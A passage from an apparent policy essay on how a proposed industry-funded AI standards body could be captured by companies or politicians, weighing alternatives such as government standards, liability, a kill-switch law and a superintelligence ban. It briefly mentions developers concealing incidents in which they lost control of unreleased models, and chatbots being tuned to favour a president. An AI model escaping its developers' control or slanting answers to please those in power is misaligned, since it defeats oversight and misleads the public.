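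The second step is to show a shift away from that goal. The body does not exist, so it has no record to examine, and one can only compare the plan with what would otherwise happen. An industry-funded body would probably be a shift towards the companies' interests if Congress were about to create a licensing agency, but it could be an improvement if the alternative were more voluntary testing.

The third step needs evidence of intent and effective action. The companies' leaders have clearly supported the plan in public, but we can't tell from this whether they want to weaken protection for the public. They might want predictable rules, common standards that bind their competitors, or both. Internal messages or a pattern of edits to draft standards could help settle this.

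The proposal doesn't meet the standard for proven capture, but it would give companies unusually good opportunities to capture the regulator. They would fund it and help write the standards, and five to ten large members could coordinate much more easily than the thousands of firms that fund FINRA. Under the Treasury Secretary's similar plan, banks would also have some influence. They want protection from cyberattacks but may care less about other risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

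Congress could make it easier to detect if companies later capture the standards body. It could write the body's purpose into law and, before the body begins work, have government testers publish the tests they would recommend. It could also require members to submit every proposed change to a standard in writing. If the body then dropped a test that one of its largest funders had failed, outsiders could see what had changed and who had asked for it.

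Even a weakly captured regulator might be better than none. If it stopped half the dangerous releases that a fully public regulator would stop, the public would still be safer. But accepting it would be a mistake if legislators treated it as a reason not to create a stronger one.

### Could politicians or other interests misuse the regulator?

AI threatens the income of many powerful groups besides AI companies' competitors. Ball lists schools and universities, healthcare, financial services, lawyers and media companies. He worries that a central AI regulator would become a "chokepoint" where these groups could all press for rules that slow the technology or make it less useful. Lawyers, for example, might ask the regulator to require a licensed lawyer to review every legal document an AI system writes. Such a rule would catch some mistakes, but it would also protect lawyers' fees. Ball thinks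 elected legislators should settle conflicts like this openly instead of leaving them to an apparently technical agency.

He accepts that interest groups will lobby over AI whatever form regulation takes. His objection applies most strongly to an agency with authority over AI in general. A regulator that could act only on catastrophic risks from a few frontier developers would have no power to protect lawyers' fees, so lawyers would have little reason to lobby it.

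Politicians are harder to keep out. A president could delay the models of a company that criticised him and quickly approve those of a company that supported him. Even without being asked, a developer that needed permission for its next release might change how its chatbot answers questions about the president, and the public would have trouble finding out. The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the removal of CAISI's director after four days, suggest that the risk is real.

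Research on older regulators suggests that political control can matter as much as industry pressure. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied responses to mining accidents and found that political appointees affected how the US mine safety agency acted, beyond the industry's influence. Christopher Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and which many people regard as a typical captured agency. According to Moss and Carpenter, he concluded that some of the pro-industry pressure came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. An AI agency told both to promote and to restrain American AI could have the same problem.

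Fixed terms for the regulator's leaders, written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal would make favouritism harder. They would also make the regulator slower, and voters would find it harder to hold its leaders responsible if a president could not dismiss them. Carpenter and Moss think industries may find it easier to weaken rules inside an agency that has become independent of the legislature. A regulator that is protected from politicians should therefore still work in public.

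### What critics would do instead

Some critics would keep companies out of rule-writing altogether. On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals asked US senators, in a letter published by ARI (2026), to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and a federal law that lets states go further. One signatory, the Future of Life Institute, had called in its 2023 letter for developers to work with policymakers. The two positions are compatible if working with policymakers means handing over information and obeying the rules.

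Government-written standards would still depend on what developers know. The signatories complain that companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. Officials can't write a good standard for behaviour they don't know about, so they would need a legal power to demand the information. Moss and Carpenter describe a theoretical analysis in which the political scientist Nolan McCarty found that regulators of complex industries sometimes have to rely on companies for information, even if the regulators care only about the public. The resulting rules favour the industry somewhat, but they may still be better than a ban or no rules at all.

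Legislators can reduce this dependence by writing simple rules. In July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies that develop advanced AI to keep a way to suspend or shut down their systems. Legislators can decide that such a switch should exist without an AI company's help, but inspectors would need access to the company's systems to check that it works, especially if copies of a model are running in several places.

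Other critics think existing law is enough. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that people have repeatedly panicked about new technologies, from the printing press to the elevator, and that the laws they passed in response often protected established companies and blocked experiments. He prefers general rules on injury, contracts, fraud and crime, which judges can adapt case by case. Because these rules don't name a technology, AI companies have less opportunity to influence their wording, and the rules don't go out of date when models change.

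Liability works best for harm that is fairly common and that a company can afford to pay for. If a chatbot defames someone, a court can look at what it wrote and award damages. Liability gives much less protection against a catastrophe. A company with $20 billion in assets that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for at most a fifth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Courts also act only after people have been hurt. Ball, who is sceptical of central regulation, adds that if AI agents could commit 10,000 frauds a day, the police could not keep up by pursuing each one afterwards.

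Liability also depends on information that developers hold. To show that a company was careless, an injured person has to learn what its tests found and what its managers knew. Courts can order a company to hand over documents that show this, but only once there is a lawsuit, and a victim may not know which model harmed her. Even under strict liability, she would have to trace the harm to the company. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been revising a 2023 AI safety bill, and WLRN cites a Politico report that drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating harm from their models. The effect of that duty would depend on whether victims or officials could get the evidence to enforce it.

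The most drastic alternative is a ban. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently forbid companies to develop or deploy "superintelligence". According to WLRN, their summary defines this as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government. A ban would leave companies fewer details to negotiate than a long safety code would. But so much would depend on the definition that every developer whose AI was close to meeting it would have a reason to lobby over it.

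Someone would have to decide whether a particular model was human-competitive. The term could cover a system that does most office tasks as well as an average worker, or only one that equals the best experts at everything. The developer would have the best evidence, but also the strongest reason to report that its model fell short. Officials could enforce a limit on computing power with less help from developers, but computing power only roughly tracks what a model can do.

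All three alternatives therefore still need information that developers hold, but they have the advantage of giving companies much less say over the wording of the rules than joint drafting does. If the law lets officials or courts compel disclosure, none of the three needs developers to volunteer as much information as they do now.

### Which safeguards work?

Regulators already use several defences against capture, and Moss and Carpenter's review suggests that some work better than people assume. But much of the evidence comes from case studies of agencies that differ from an AI regulator in many ways, so we can be more confident that these defences can work than that they would work for an AI regulator.

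The most basic safeguard is to publish draft rules and let anyone comment. Steven Croley's case studies suggest that companies would find out what an agency was doing anyway, but that this helps public-interest groups and journalists keep up. Comments do not guarantee influence. Tran and colleagues cite research by Susan Webb Yackee and others which found that businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment. An AI regulator should therefore publish what each company asked for, in meetings as well as in written comments, and explain which changes it accepted.

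Opponents of a company's position need enough expertise to be useful. In a study of the US Department of Transportation, Yackee found that state and local officials could counterbalance business when they commented on federal rules. Officials from California and New York could do this for AI, because they will have experience enforcing their own states' laws. Daniel Schwarcz's work on consumer representatives suggests that they do best when they share a clear purpose and have expertise and public legitimacy. A single unpaid consumer advocate on a committee of AI engineers would probably achieve little. A few publicly funded technical staff who work only for such representatives would give them a better chance.

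The regulator's expertise matters at least as much. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American agencies that protect public health with the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The health agencies had built up their own scientific expertise and were more independent of the industries they regulated than the firearms bureau was of gun dealers. The comparison can't prove that expertise caused the independence, because gun dealers also have unusually strong political allies. But an agency that can repeat a developer's test has better grounds to disagree with the developer than one that can only read the developer's report. Paying for that expertise through a levy fixed by law, and keeping staff on loan from developers away from their employers' models, would help preserve the regulator's independence.

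Splitting authority between several regulators is more doubtful. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in a mathematical model that this can prevent collusion, because each regulator has only part of the information and a company has to win over more of them. But McCarty's work suggests that splitting authority could make things worse if the problem is a shortage of expertise. The United States would gain little by dividing 20 or 30 technical employees among three agencies. It could instead keep the testers together and let someone else decide whether to stop a model, as long as the testers could publish their advice.

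Courts can strike down a rule that lacks sound reasoning or evidence. Judges with lifetime appointments are also harder for an industry to influence than officials who may want a job in it. But as the legal scholar Elizabeth Magill acknowledges, courts act only after a regulator has made its decision, and only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. These limits matter most if the main danger is weak regulation. A company that dislikes a strict rule can easily show that the rule affects it, while members of the public may have no way to challenge an agency for failing to act. Congress could set deadlines for the regulator to respond to serious incidents, and let states or public-interest groups sue if it missed them. A White House office already reviews the costs and benefits of major federal rules, and Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz propose that it also examine agencies' failures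 to act. That would help less with AI if the pressure for weak regulation came from the White House.

Some of the best evidence supports publicity as a check on industry influence. After national reporting on the contamination at Love Canal in New York, Congress passed a law in 1980 to clean up toxic waste, despite the chemical industry's objections. Gordon and Hafer found that mine safety regulators became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. Ideally, AI regulators wouldn't need a disaster first. Journalists can report on a failed test or a weakened standard only if someone tells them about it, so the regulator should be legally required to publish its findings, with dangerous technical details removed. Neither the companies nor the White House should be able to veto publication.
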